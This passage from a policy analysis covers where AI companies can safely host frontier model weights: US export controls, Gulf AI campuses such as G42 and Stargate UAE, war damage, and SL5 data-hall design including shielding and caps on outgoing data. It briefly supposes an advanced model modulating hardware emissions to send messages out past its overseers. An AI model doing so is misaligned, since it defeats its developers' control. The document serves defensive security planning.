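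The restrictions ended in stages. On June 26, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce dropped the license requirement on Mythos for named organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to general users the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and a share of its computing power for joint testing. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenges the order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that during the same period the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

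The directive concerned misuse, and the weights never moved. It still matters to the choice of country, because a government changed the terms for a model three days after its release, on a Friday evening, with immediate effect. If Anthropic had kept a copy of the weights in Germany, it would probably have needed a license to move the copy to Britain or to let its German engineers work on it, though not to bring it back to the United States. The June 26 letter lists exports, re-exports and transfers within a country among the steps that had needed a license. In an emergency, a company's home government could order it to stop using its own foreign backup sites.

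The incident also shows why a company needs to know the nationality of everyone who can access the weights. An order like this one stops work on the model until the company can separate the staff covered by the order from everyone else, which may take days at an American site. At a foreign site, nearly all the staff are foreign nationals, so work stops until the US government grants a license.

### Terms that change during construction

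Chip rules have been just as unstable. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. In July it lifted the license requirements for the United Arab Emirates, along with the security conditions on earlier shipments. In November it tightened its controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and for data centers elsewhere that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. BIS filed the rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later.

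In the five countries, buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the new license requirement if the exporter reports the sale. An American AI company can therefore still equip a data hall in Malaysia, but a local landlord who planned to buy the chips and rent them out may now need a license.

All of these changes, from the Diffusion Rule to the November rule, happened within 22 months. Since the largest sites take up to two years to build, a company that chose a foreign site in January 2025 could have seen the rules change several times before it switched on the first server. A favorable rule gives a company reason to expect chips this year, but only weak grounds for counting on them in year eight of a lease.

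### What to place abroad

The risk depends heavily on what the site does.

| Use of the site | What a government in control of it could take | Diffusion Rule, outside the allied countries |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | Weights, all copies saved along the way, and the training code | Only with permission |
| Storing an encrypted copy with the key at home | Nothing readable | Allowed in an allied company's facility that met the security conditions |
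| Serving a leading model | Weights in the memory of running machines | Same conditions as storage, since the weights have to be there |
| Serving a model no better than open ones | Weights that add little to what anyone can download | No special conditions on the weights |

Training is the worst workload to place abroad because it exposes the company's methods as well as the weights, needs skilled staff on site, and happens before anyone knows how dangerous the model will be. An encrypted backup is the best. Since 2016, US export rules have not counted sending or storing properly end-to-end encrypted technology as an export, unless it is stored in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. This exemption applies less clearly to a server that decrypts the weights to run them.

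Serving models abroad is the hard case because customers want it. A cautious company could run only older models abroad and answer requests for its newest one from home. Given how closely open models follow the best closed ones, the foreign data centers would run models about a year old. Customers would wait a fraction of a second longer for the newest model, and some could not use it because their country requires local processing. The company would also lose sales to less careful competitors, which is the main reason to doubt that companies will adopt this policy unless a government requires it of all of them.

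### Questions for a proposed host country

The answers belong in writing, from local lawyers and where possible from the government itself, before the company signs anything.

- Who can order entry to the hall, and may the AI company be told? A public court order that the company can contest is the best answer.
- Can the state compel local staff to help in secret, and what happens to someone who refuses?
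- Can it order a company to weaken encryption or hand over keys, including keys that are in another country?
- Has it ever used emergency powers against a foreign-owned company, and how quickly did the courts review the decision?
- Which other governments can give orders to the operator, its parent company or the owner of the chips?
- If a treaty or special zone offers protection, does it cover private companies, and how much notice must the host give to end it?
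- Which US licenses does the site depend on, and what could it still run if Washington withdrew them overnight?
- May the company erase the weights and shut the hall down without permission? A host that treats the site as critical national infrastructure may forbid it.

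## Gulf AI campuses in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are planning AI data centers on the scale of the largest American ones, and American companies have agreed to build or rent there. The UAE has gone furthest, and its partner in nearly every deal is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. An AI company renting from G42 therefore has less reason than it would elsewhere to hope that its landlord would contest an improper government order, or at least warn it.

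US officials have worried mostly about *diversion*, in which Chinese users get American chips by smuggling them or renting them over the internet. Preventing diversion requires checking where the chips are and who the customers are. But weights can be stolen from a chip that is in the right place and serves an approved customer, if a technician copies its memory or a hacker breaks into the control plane. Some measures, such as vetting staff, help against both, but most of the Gulf terms made public are about diversion.

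### Microsoft and G42

In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although no government is a party to it. Microsoft (2025) describes it as a binding framework that the companies developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. The agreement holds both companies to at least US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks.

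The text of Microsoft's agreement with G42 is not public. The best account of its terms comes from Microsoft president Brad Smith's interview with Reuters, published by Free Malaysia Today as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). G42 must check who its customers are, keep Chinese firms from training AI models on Microsoft's technology, and comply with US rules as they change. Microsoft can impose financial penalties on G42, enforce them through arbitration in London, and seize G42's assets in many countries, so it does not depend on Emirati courts.

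These remedies suit a breach that leaves evidence, such as renting chips to a banned customer. They do much less to protect model weights, because Microsoft would first have to discover that the weights had been copied and prove who copied them. If the UAE's intelligence service copied them, G42 might not have broken the agreement.

Early on, Smith told Reuters that the deal could move to a second phase in which Microsoft would export model weights, but there was no firm timeline and the companies had not decided how to protect them. Nobody could yet keep weights encrypted while a model was running, and Smith thought promising methods were at least a year away. One alternative was a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of the data center for the weights and chips, with restricted access. Microsoft did not mention such a vault in its long account of its UAE business in November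 2025.

Michael McCaul, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, told Reuters that lawmakers still had no comprehensive briefing on the deal and worried about Chinese espionage in the UAE. The House China Select Committee asked the National Intelligence Council for a formal assessment of the risks. The Biden White House viewed the deal more favorably because it pushed out Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. According to Fortune (2024), the White House official Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's work as an alternative to Huawei "generally a positive development".

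The US government put its own conditions in the license for Microsoft's chips, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Microsoft had to close the facility to anyone working for the Chinese government or an organization headquartered in China, and to personnel from other countries under a US arms embargo. Nobody could use the chips to train models for people from those countries. The entry ban is the only reported condition that clearly helps protect weights, but it doesn't restrict Emirati staff or the Emirati state.

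*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a late-2024 visit by American researchers to a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. The UAE government paid some of the delegation's travel costs. G42 and Microsoft told the visitors that security matched typical US commercial standards, with more than 100 controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security measures. The visitors found this plausible but couldn't verify it, and they doubted that commercial controls would be enough against a state attacker, whether the data center was in the UAE or the United States.

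The hosts' business ties bear on who else might get near the machines. The Emirati telecoms company e& owned 40% of Khazna and had signed an agreement with Huawei in February 2024 to make its infrastructure, including data centers, more energy-efficient. G42 had discarded Chinese hardware that it valued at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, and Microsoft staff witnessed some of the removal. The CSIS report also describes press investigations into DarkMatter, a state-controlled Emirati firm that hacked journalists and activists for years. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. This history is relevant to an AI company judging whether its host would spy on a tenant.

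### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the U.S. and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 would build the campus and operate it with several American companies. Only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers would get the computing power, and the two governments would work together on stricter customer checks.

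Unlike the Microsoft deal, this one rests on a framework between governments. A summary on the Commerce Department's website, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, promises that the campus will meet "robust US security standards" but doesn't name any. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the White House announced protections against diversion and an Emirati commitment to finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, promised regular audits, third-party checks and active oversight by both governments. Nobody has announced who the third parties are or whether they will check anything beyond the chips.

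The first tenant signed up within a week. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster on the campus, part of OpenAI's worldwide building program. According to SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 builds the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle operate it, Nvidia supplies the servers and Cisco provides network security. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as a safe and secure way to help allies gain access to AI but gives no detail on how OpenAI will protect its weights there.

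The companies have been less clear about who owns the hardware. G42 probably owns a good part of it. The US government licensed chips for G42 to buy, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has spoken of clusters in the UAE that G42 uses and owns. If so, G42 or its subsidiaries control the building and the machines that hold the weights, while OpenAI and Oracle control what runs on them. Operating the cluster gives OpenAI more say over access than an ordinary cloud customer has, but OpenAI does not decide who can enter the campus, lay the cables or install the cooling.

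### The November 2025 chip licenses

Chips for the Gulf campuses arrived slowly. On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data center, half the capacity Stargate UAE planned to open in 2026. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year. The first batch, of unknown size, had reached the UAE by May 2026.

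The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and assigned BIS to monitor compliance. The department did not list the requirements. In January 2026 Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who supports the exports, urged the government to publish them so companies would know the standards for site security, cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. Without the text, an AI company that wanted to put weights in one of these data centers could not tell whether the license terms protected them at all.

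Microsoft received separate licenses in September 2025 for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, on top of 21,500 under the Biden-era licenses. It described the new safeguards as "updated and stringent" but did not publish them either.

### G42's own controls

G42 addresses security mainly by pointing to its Regulated Technology Environment, the secure system in which it runs licensed American chips. On its website, G42 lists physical and electronic access controls, staff screening, constant monitoring and logging, and separation of licensed systems from others. It says the design follows NIST SP 800-53 principles and that both governments guided its development. G42 also said the environment was approved under BIS guidelines, in a statement reproduced by the Dubai radio station Hit 96.7 in November 2025.

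These measures would help protect weights as well as chips, because a thief has to get past the same doors and logs. But G42 publishes only a description of its rules, so outsiders can't see how strictly it screens staff or how much data may leave the hall. The environment is also meant to keep data inside the country. Circuit's *Core42 walks tightrope between AI growth and global regulation* reports that Core42, G42's cloud company, developed it for that purpose and calls it a "sovereign wrapper" for public clouds such as Microsoft's. Such a wrapper protects Emirati government data from foreigners, but an American AI company needs its weights protected from the people who run the building.

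G42 is also piloting what it calls a Common Operating Picture, a system that would show US officials where American chips are and who is using them. G42 plans to use cryptographic methods to track the work on its clusters down to single tokens. Helberg called the system a voluntary framework in remarks that the UAE Embassy reproduces in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. It could help considerably against chip diversion, since checking customers at sign-up reveals little about who uses the chips a year later. It does much less against weight theft, because a thief can copy weights from memory without producing any tokens. Monitoring every workload also requires deep access to the machines, so the AI company should ask who can change the system's code.

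### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category for close US allies. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on July 14. The change sounds like an end to chip licenses for the whole country, but it is narrower than that. Under Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS still requires a license for advanced chips unless the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three parts:

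- **The UAE government**, including the armed forces, but excluding state-owned companies and contractors.
- **G42 and Core42.** Their approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it. To keep it they must become US companies by then or apply again.
- **Eight American companies and their subsidiaries:** Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

The builder and both operators of Stargate UAE are on the list, so the project can now import its chips without a license. Anthropic is not on the list. Other companies can ask to join, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. BIS weighs each applicant's compliance record case by case, and there is no published minimum security standard for data halls.

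The rule does not define what it means for G42 to "become" a US company, as the law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). Just Security mentions reports that Emirati officials promised American investors would own a majority of G42. That would give US courts and regulators more power over G42, but Abu Dhabi's police and intelligence services would keep the same power over the site.

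The government's stated reasons for easing the controls are mostly military and commercial, and do not include weight security. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support in the US campaign against Iran (Operation Epic Fury), and its renewed promise to match its data centers with investment in American ones. In the rule itself, BIS also praises the UAE's export controls and notes that a BIS officer is stationed in the country to watch for diversion.

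Just Security's authors argue that Washington gave up a great deal for little in return:

- Chinese customers may find it easier to rent American chips in the UAE, because the limits on remote access were conditions of export licenses that no longer apply.
- Weights may be harder to protect, because the US government now has less visibility and legal authority there.
- The UAE seems to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia.
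- Trump's family has financial links to Sheikh Tahnoon, who bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture that the Trump and Witkoff families founded.

The point about Chinese customers is the best supported, though BIS has since closed part of the gap. Its rules on dangerous end uses and users still apply to the approved companies, and its November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips going to data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Nobody has yet tested how that rule applies to a company on the UAE list. The point about weights is harder to judge because the old license conditions were secret. If those conditions covered only diversion, ending them removed little protection for weights. But BIS could have tightened them at any time, and it can no longer do that for the approved companies.

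The table sets out what is publicly known about each provision.

| Provision | What it guards | Who checks | Is the text public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement, 2024 | Mainly chips; its general security standards also help weights | Microsoft, with arbitration in London | No |
| Microsoft's chip license, 2024 | Mainly chips; the ban on staff tied to China also helps weights | BIS | No, only press reports |
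| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Chips | Both governments and unnamed third parties | Summary only |
| Licenses for G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Unknown | BIS | No |
| Regulated Technology Environment | Chips and, indirectly, weights | G42, with guidance from both governments | Description only |
| Common Operating Picture | Chips | G42, which shares data with US officials | Description only |
| July 2026 rule | Chips | BIS, when it approves a company | Yes |

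Only one provision has been published in full, and it contains no security conditions for the data halls. An AI company that wants its weights protected in the UAE therefore has to get that protection through its own agreements with G42, Oracle or Microsoft.

### How Saudi terms differ

In November 2025 the Commerce Department announced the Saudi and Emirati licenses in one statement, with the same number of chips and the same wording on security. The two countries' terms have differed since July 2026. Saudi Arabia did not move to Country Group A:5, so Humain still needs a license for advanced chips, and BIS can still attach conditions to it. On paper, American weights now have a better chance of government-imposed protection in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE, provided the license conditions cover weights. A Just Security article predicts that Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states will seek an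 arrangement like the UAE's, and Morgan Lewis regards the July rule as the likely template if Washington agrees.

Humain's plans are as large as G42's. According to Business Recorder, it has announced the purchase of 600,000 Nvidia chips and, with Elon Musk's xAI, a 500-megawatt site. The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب*, an article on Gulf projects continuing despite the war, that in September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and still planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. If xAI runs its own models at the joint site, their weights will be in a country where, according to CSIS, Chinese firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime have been expanding through joint ventures. Saudi Arabia's draft law on data embassies would not change who guards the site.

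### The war and the redesign

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again.

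The UAE is redesigning its planned AI campus after Iranian attacks, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Four of them said the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Two confirmed that the existing site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and was attacked during the war. The first gigawatt is likely to go ahead there with some added protection. For later sites, officials are considering underground halls, and facilities inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. They are also planning air defenses, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review.

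Most of these defenses protect against missiles but do little against spies. Thick concrete and interceptor batteries won't stop a technician with a valid badge or detect a tampered cooling pump. Building underground helps with both threats, because a buried hall has fewer entrances to guard and rock weakens the electromagnetic signals that a TEMPEST attacker tries to pick up. Cable shafts and air ducts can still carry signals out, so a bunker needs the same tests as any other shielded building.

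Defending a campus against missiles and repairing it after a strike can both make spying easier. Air defenses bring soldiers and military contractors onto or near the site, and the AI company cannot vet them. A strike brings in firefighters and emergency engineers, and replacement parts arrive through disrupted supply chains with less time for inspection. A spy could also take drives from a wrecked hall, which is another reason to encrypt them and hold the keys outside the country.

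Splitting the campus across several sites limits what one strike can destroy, but it gives spies more places to try. Each site has its own guards, technicians and visitors, and each site that serves a model holds a copy of its weights. As an invented example, if spies had a 2% chance a year of succeeding at any one site, and the sites were independent, their chance of succeeding at one or more of five sites would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10% a year. Real sites would not be fully independent. If the same control plane runs all five, a hacker who takes it over reaches every copy at once.

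The number of links to defend depends on what the sites do. Five sites need ten connections if they all exchange data directly, but only four if the others all connect to one central site. Sites that only serve models barely need connections for the weights, because the company can deliver each new model on encrypted drives. Training a model across several sites requires fast, constant links, which would carry the data a spy wants. The draft SL5 standard's single-facility rule may prohibit such training. A dispersed Gulf network is therefore tolerable for serving models but a poor choice for training them at high security.

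Future tenants that ask now can also have shielding, separate entrances and limited cable routes included in the redesign, along with the blast protection. Most of the campus's 5 gigawatts are still unbuilt, and Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan.

### Which models will run there

Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that it used its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft itself, as well as open-source ones. If the models run on those chips, the weights of some closed American models have been in Emirati data centers since at least 2025. Microsoft did not name the versions.

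Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that Abu Dhabi's government uses OpenAI models to check applications against its regulations, starting with food imports. The models run on chips in UAE data centers through OpenAI's local inference service. On November 2, OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, a G42 subsidiary, to bring its models to the UAE's government, businesses and schools.

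Stargate UAE will add much more capacity. As of late October, the first 200 megawatts were still due to operate in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. G42 and OpenAI have described the cluster mostly as a place to serve users across the region. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the completed cluster would be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced AI models. OpenAI has not announced which models it will place there or whether it will train any there.

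Ellison's promise leaves open whether the newest weights have to be in Abu Dhabi, since OpenAI could run those models in the United States and answer requests from there. But the pressure to send the weights will grow over a five-year agreement, because the government will want its sensitive work done on local machines and a customer that has paid for a gigawatt of chips will not want to run last year's model on them. OpenAI can still refuse if its contracts let it decide separately for each model whether to send the weights.

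### The case for building in the Gulf

The strongest argument for building in the UAE is that AI companies wait years for power connections in the United States, while the UAE has more generating capacity than it uses. CSIS cites forecasts by PwC Middle East, a consultancy, that the country will be able to generate an average of 26.6 gigawatts in 2030 and will use 21.2. A 5-gigawatt campus would take up nearly all of the 5.4-gigawatt difference. The forecast allows for some growth in data centers, but CSIS could not establish how much. Filling the whole campus would probably require new power stations, and Emirati officials expect a second nuclear plant to take seven to ten years.

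The Gulf's speed advantage is smaller than its reputation suggests. A Just Security article estimates that before the war the UAE needed about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center, compared with two years in the United States. Under the article's fairly mild assumptions that the war delays construction by six months, raises building costs by 10% and adds a yearly insurance premium of 0.5% of the investment, a data center in the UAE earns less than one in the United States. Construction costs do not obviously favor the Gulf either. Khazna expected to build a 100-megawatt site for $272 million, or about $2.7 million per megawatt, but its chief executive put the average for new sites at $8 million to $12 million per megawatt, about the same as in the United States.

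A data center in the Gulf can serve some customers that a distant one cannot. Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country, and other governments in the region have similar rules. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, and serving them from there shortens response times a little. These are reasons to run models in the Gulf, but not to train them there.

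The political argument for the Gulf campuses is that Chinese companies will step in if American ones stay away. The UAE gave up a good deal of Chinese technology to get American chips, and officials told the CSIS researchers that AI was the part of the economy where they had to decouple from China. Soliman adds that the United States needs capacity abroad to stay ahead of China in computing power. The UAE's promise to fund matching data centers in America strengthens this case, because the Gulf campus then adds to American capacity instead of replacing it.

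The argument has weaknesses, though. G42's holdings in Chinese companies reportedly passed to another fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, and one Emirati strategist told CSIS that complete decoupling from China was "anathema". China also had too few advanced chips in early 2025 to equip a campus of this size, which weakens the threat to switch to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft executives hoped the company's cloud would lock the UAE into American technology, but G42 was already buying chips from several makers so that it could change suppliers.

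Even if fully accepted, the political argument shows only that American companies should sell computing power and good models in the Gulf. They can do both without placing their most dangerous weights there, because a model only slightly better than the best open models is enough to compete with Huawei. A company that serves its newest model from Abu Dhabi depends on the host government's continued goodwill and has no published security standard to rely on if that goodwill ends.

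## Designing security into the building

The plot, floor, walls, and cable and pipe routes are the hardest parts of a data hall for an AI company to change after it opens. The SL5 Standard is the most detailed public guide to these early decisions. Thiergart and colleagues limited version 0.1 to measures that take years to prepare, and they warn that companies cannot add them quickly once they are urgently needed.

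The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls, so it lists only what a company must add to that catalog or tighten in it. A site that met all the draft's requirements would still need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The draft's building rules draw on ICD 705, the directive that governs SCIFs, the rooms and buildings where US agencies and contractors handle sensitive intelligence. A space that follows these rules is called a Red Zone, and every machine with a network path to the protected weights must be in one. The US Defense Department's building criteria, *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023), show how such projects run in practice.

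### The plot, the walls and the doors

Thiergart and colleagues want protection to start outside the hall, with fences, building access controls and controlled areas that give guards several chances to notice an intruder. These layers need land, so companies should consider them when they choose a site. Land also helps against TEMPEST attacks, because a radio signal in open air loses three quarters of its power each time the distance doubles. An empty strip around the hall therefore works as cheap shielding. A company that leases one building on a shared campus can't add the strip later if another tenant's building stands there.

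Alarm rules affect the site plan too. Under the SCIF rules, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the secret material in approved safes, and within five minutes if it is left out in the room. Staff can't lock a running server in a safe, so a data hall would presumably need the five-minute response. On a rural campus, that would mean keeping guards on site, with a post close to the hall.

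DoD tells designers to protect all six sides of a Red Zone, including the floor and ceiling. An office SCIF has only a few ducts and cables passing through its walls, but a 100 MW data hall turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and the pipes and ducts that carry the heat away also have to cross the perimeter. Builders can seal each opening fairly easily while they install the pipes. Once the hall is running, sealing the openings means shutting down cooling loops, and the racks are in the way of any work on the floor.

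A trustworthy construction history is the hardest thing to add to a building later. A spy can hide a transmitter most easily while the walls are still open. DoD therefore forbids its project managers to award a construction contract until an accrediting official has approved a security plan for the work. In the United States, the builders must be American companies using US citizens or US persons. Abroad, the workers who close up and paint the walls need a Secret or Top Secret clearance, depending on the country. A company that used an unvetted crew would have to open its walls to show that they contain no hidden devices. For a campus in Abu Dhabi, the company would have to decide before construction starts who may build the hall.

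Thiergart and colleagues have the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the building, instead of a government official. They list as an open question whether private self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

Each entrance to a Red Zone needs a vestibule, a space between two interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone slipping in behind an authorized person. At least one vestibule has to be large enough for server racks, and none may block an escape route in a fire. DoD asks planners to reserve the space at the start. A vestibule added to a finished hall has to take space from corridors or rack positions.

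### Shielding

A landlord who builds to ordinary industry standards will probably provide no protection against TEMPEST attacks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis of the most widely used standards, found that they rarely recommend enough control of the emissions these attacks exploit outside classified settings.

The SL5 draft requires a Red Zone to have shielding that keeps radio signals inside the perimeter, and dedicated power equipment so that nobody can read secrets from fluctuations on the supply line. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include as much of this as practicable during construction. The shielding's metal layer has to be continuous, since a gap around one door can let out much of the signal that the rest blocks. Retrofitting it means working behind every pipe and cable tray on the walls. Filters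 for a large power supply also take up space in electrical rooms that designers normally use for other things.

In DoD's process, the project's security manager sends the project details to a certified TEMPEST specialist during planning, and the specialist recommends countermeasures. The manager must supply as much information as possible at that stage "to minimize costly changes", even though some facts are still unknown.

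Inside the Red Zone, the machines that process the protected models also need shielded racks. These must weaken signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, which lets through one ten-billionth of the power. The racks back up the shielding in the walls, and Thiergart and colleagues also justify them on the grounds that an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out. A company can add shielded racks later more easily than it can shield a hall, but only if the aisles, floor and cooling connections suit them.

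The draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels and whether a weight enclave must have its own rack, room or building. An architect who has to commit now can safely plan for a separate room, because a company can put a single rack in a room but can't easily wall off a rack in the middle of an open hall.

### Cables and networks

The SL5 network has an air gap, meaning no connection of any kind to outside networks, but its offices and data centers may link to each other through encrypted lines. Each link needs two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Weight enclaves inside this network have tighter rules. Only tested and signed code runs there, and researchers may not write code interactively next to the weights.

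All enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone has to run through hardened conduit with alarms. This is stricter than normal SCIF practice, which requires such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. Adding the conduit later means digging up a working campus, and perhaps someone else's land. DoD suggests avoiding much of this problem by putting the encryption equipment inside the secure area or against its wall. It also recommends placing the most sensitive area of a large building in the center, in the basement or on an upper floor, and keeping utilities and support rooms outside that area.

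An air gap is easy to get wrong when it is added to a building with ordinary wiring. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, describe the small processors on server motherboards that let administrators restart machines and change their firmware remotely. These processors use their own management network and work even when the main operating system is off. Cooling and power equipment often has remote connections for maintenance too. Isolating all of this after the building opens means finding every cable, whereas a designer can give the protected hall separate systems from the start. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how far Red Zones must separate their power, cooling and fire suppression.

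The network also needs rooms that an ordinary data center lacks. Data from outside, such as training text, has to wait in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it for hidden attacks, and people review whatever the software flags. Researchers' offices also have to be Red Zones if the computers in them connect to the SL5 network. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, concludes that keeping research ideas from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, limits on remote work and travel, and years of preparation. An AI company planning for SL5 may therefore have to convert part of its headquarters while it builds its data hall.

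### The cap on outgoing data

The last defense is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the enclave that holds the weights. At one megabit per second, copying out a 2-terabyte weight file would take about 185 days, but the link could carry about 31,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes per token.

A careful designer would assume a file smaller than two terabytes. A file of that size holds about a trillion numbers at two bytes each, and a thief with access to the enclave could first round each number to half a byte, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat but leaves it usable. The table shows both cases.

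| Cap on outgoing data | 2 TB leaves in | 0.5 TB leaves in | Text tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 310 million |
| 100 Mbit/s | 1.9 days | 11 hours | 3.1 million |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 31,000 |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 5 years | 1.3 years | 3,100 |

Extra copies weaken the cap too. If five enclaves hold the same model and spies reach all of them, they can take a fifth of the file from each, which cuts the time needed from 185 days to 37. They would probably go more slowly to hide among the legitimate traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to watch for unusual traffic and hidden messages, but the cap has to hold even if nobody notices anything. They have not set a number for the cap, and leave each company to choose one that fits its model and its attackers.

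The cap of one megabit per second would let a thousand researchers each receive 31 tokens a second, several times faster than people read. It is less well suited to automated research, the draft's main intended use. If 10,000 AI agents each sent out 50 tokens a second, they would need 16 megabits per second, enough to send out the 2-terabyte weight file in under 12 days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing more inside the enclave, where the company could strip out the model's intermediate reasoning, combine results before sending them, or send only high-level plans for weaker models outside to carry out. The enclave would then need more space, power and cooling for computers that could otherwise stand in an ordinary hall.

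A hall with SL5 protection can't serve a model to the public, because its air gap cuts it off from customers on the internet. Public service would also need too much bandwidth. If 100 million people a day each received 2,000 tokens, the text would total 0.8 terabytes a day, or an average of 74 megabits per second, and a link that fast could carry out the 2-terabyte weight file in two and a half days. Compression would lower the bandwidth needed, but traffic also peaks well above its average. A company that wanted to sell access to a model under SL5 protection would have to put a second copy in a less secure hall, and thieves would target that copy instead.

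Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to accept this because they think a developer whose model can automate AI research will earn more by using it internally than by selling it. They may be right, but a developer with a 20-year lease still needs revenue in the meantime, and competitors who keep selling will put pressure on it.

A tight bandwidth limit also makes the usual method of training across sites impractical. In that method, chips exchange updates roughly as large as the model at every step, and a step lasts seconds or minutes. At one megabit per second, a single exchange would take months. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that synchronizing once a day, with the updates carried on encrypted drives, might work for some training.

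The industry is instead moving toward training models across distant sites. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft's network of dedicated fiber, which lets distant data centers train a model together in near real time, and they warn that attackers could target such links. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether any long-distance link can withstand attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in series. A company that buys several medium-sized campuses instead of one large one is betting that the links between them can be secured against such an attack.

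### A design for inference only

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a narrower facility that only runs finished models and does no training. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts joined by data diodes, devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. An intruder who gets a message in through a diode cannot get a reply back the same way, which defeats most remote hacking. Engineers would also prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as specified.

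RAND believes such a site could be built today with proven technology and rates it at SL5. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The two judgments are compatible because the new site does much less, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin. No one has yet shown that such a building works.

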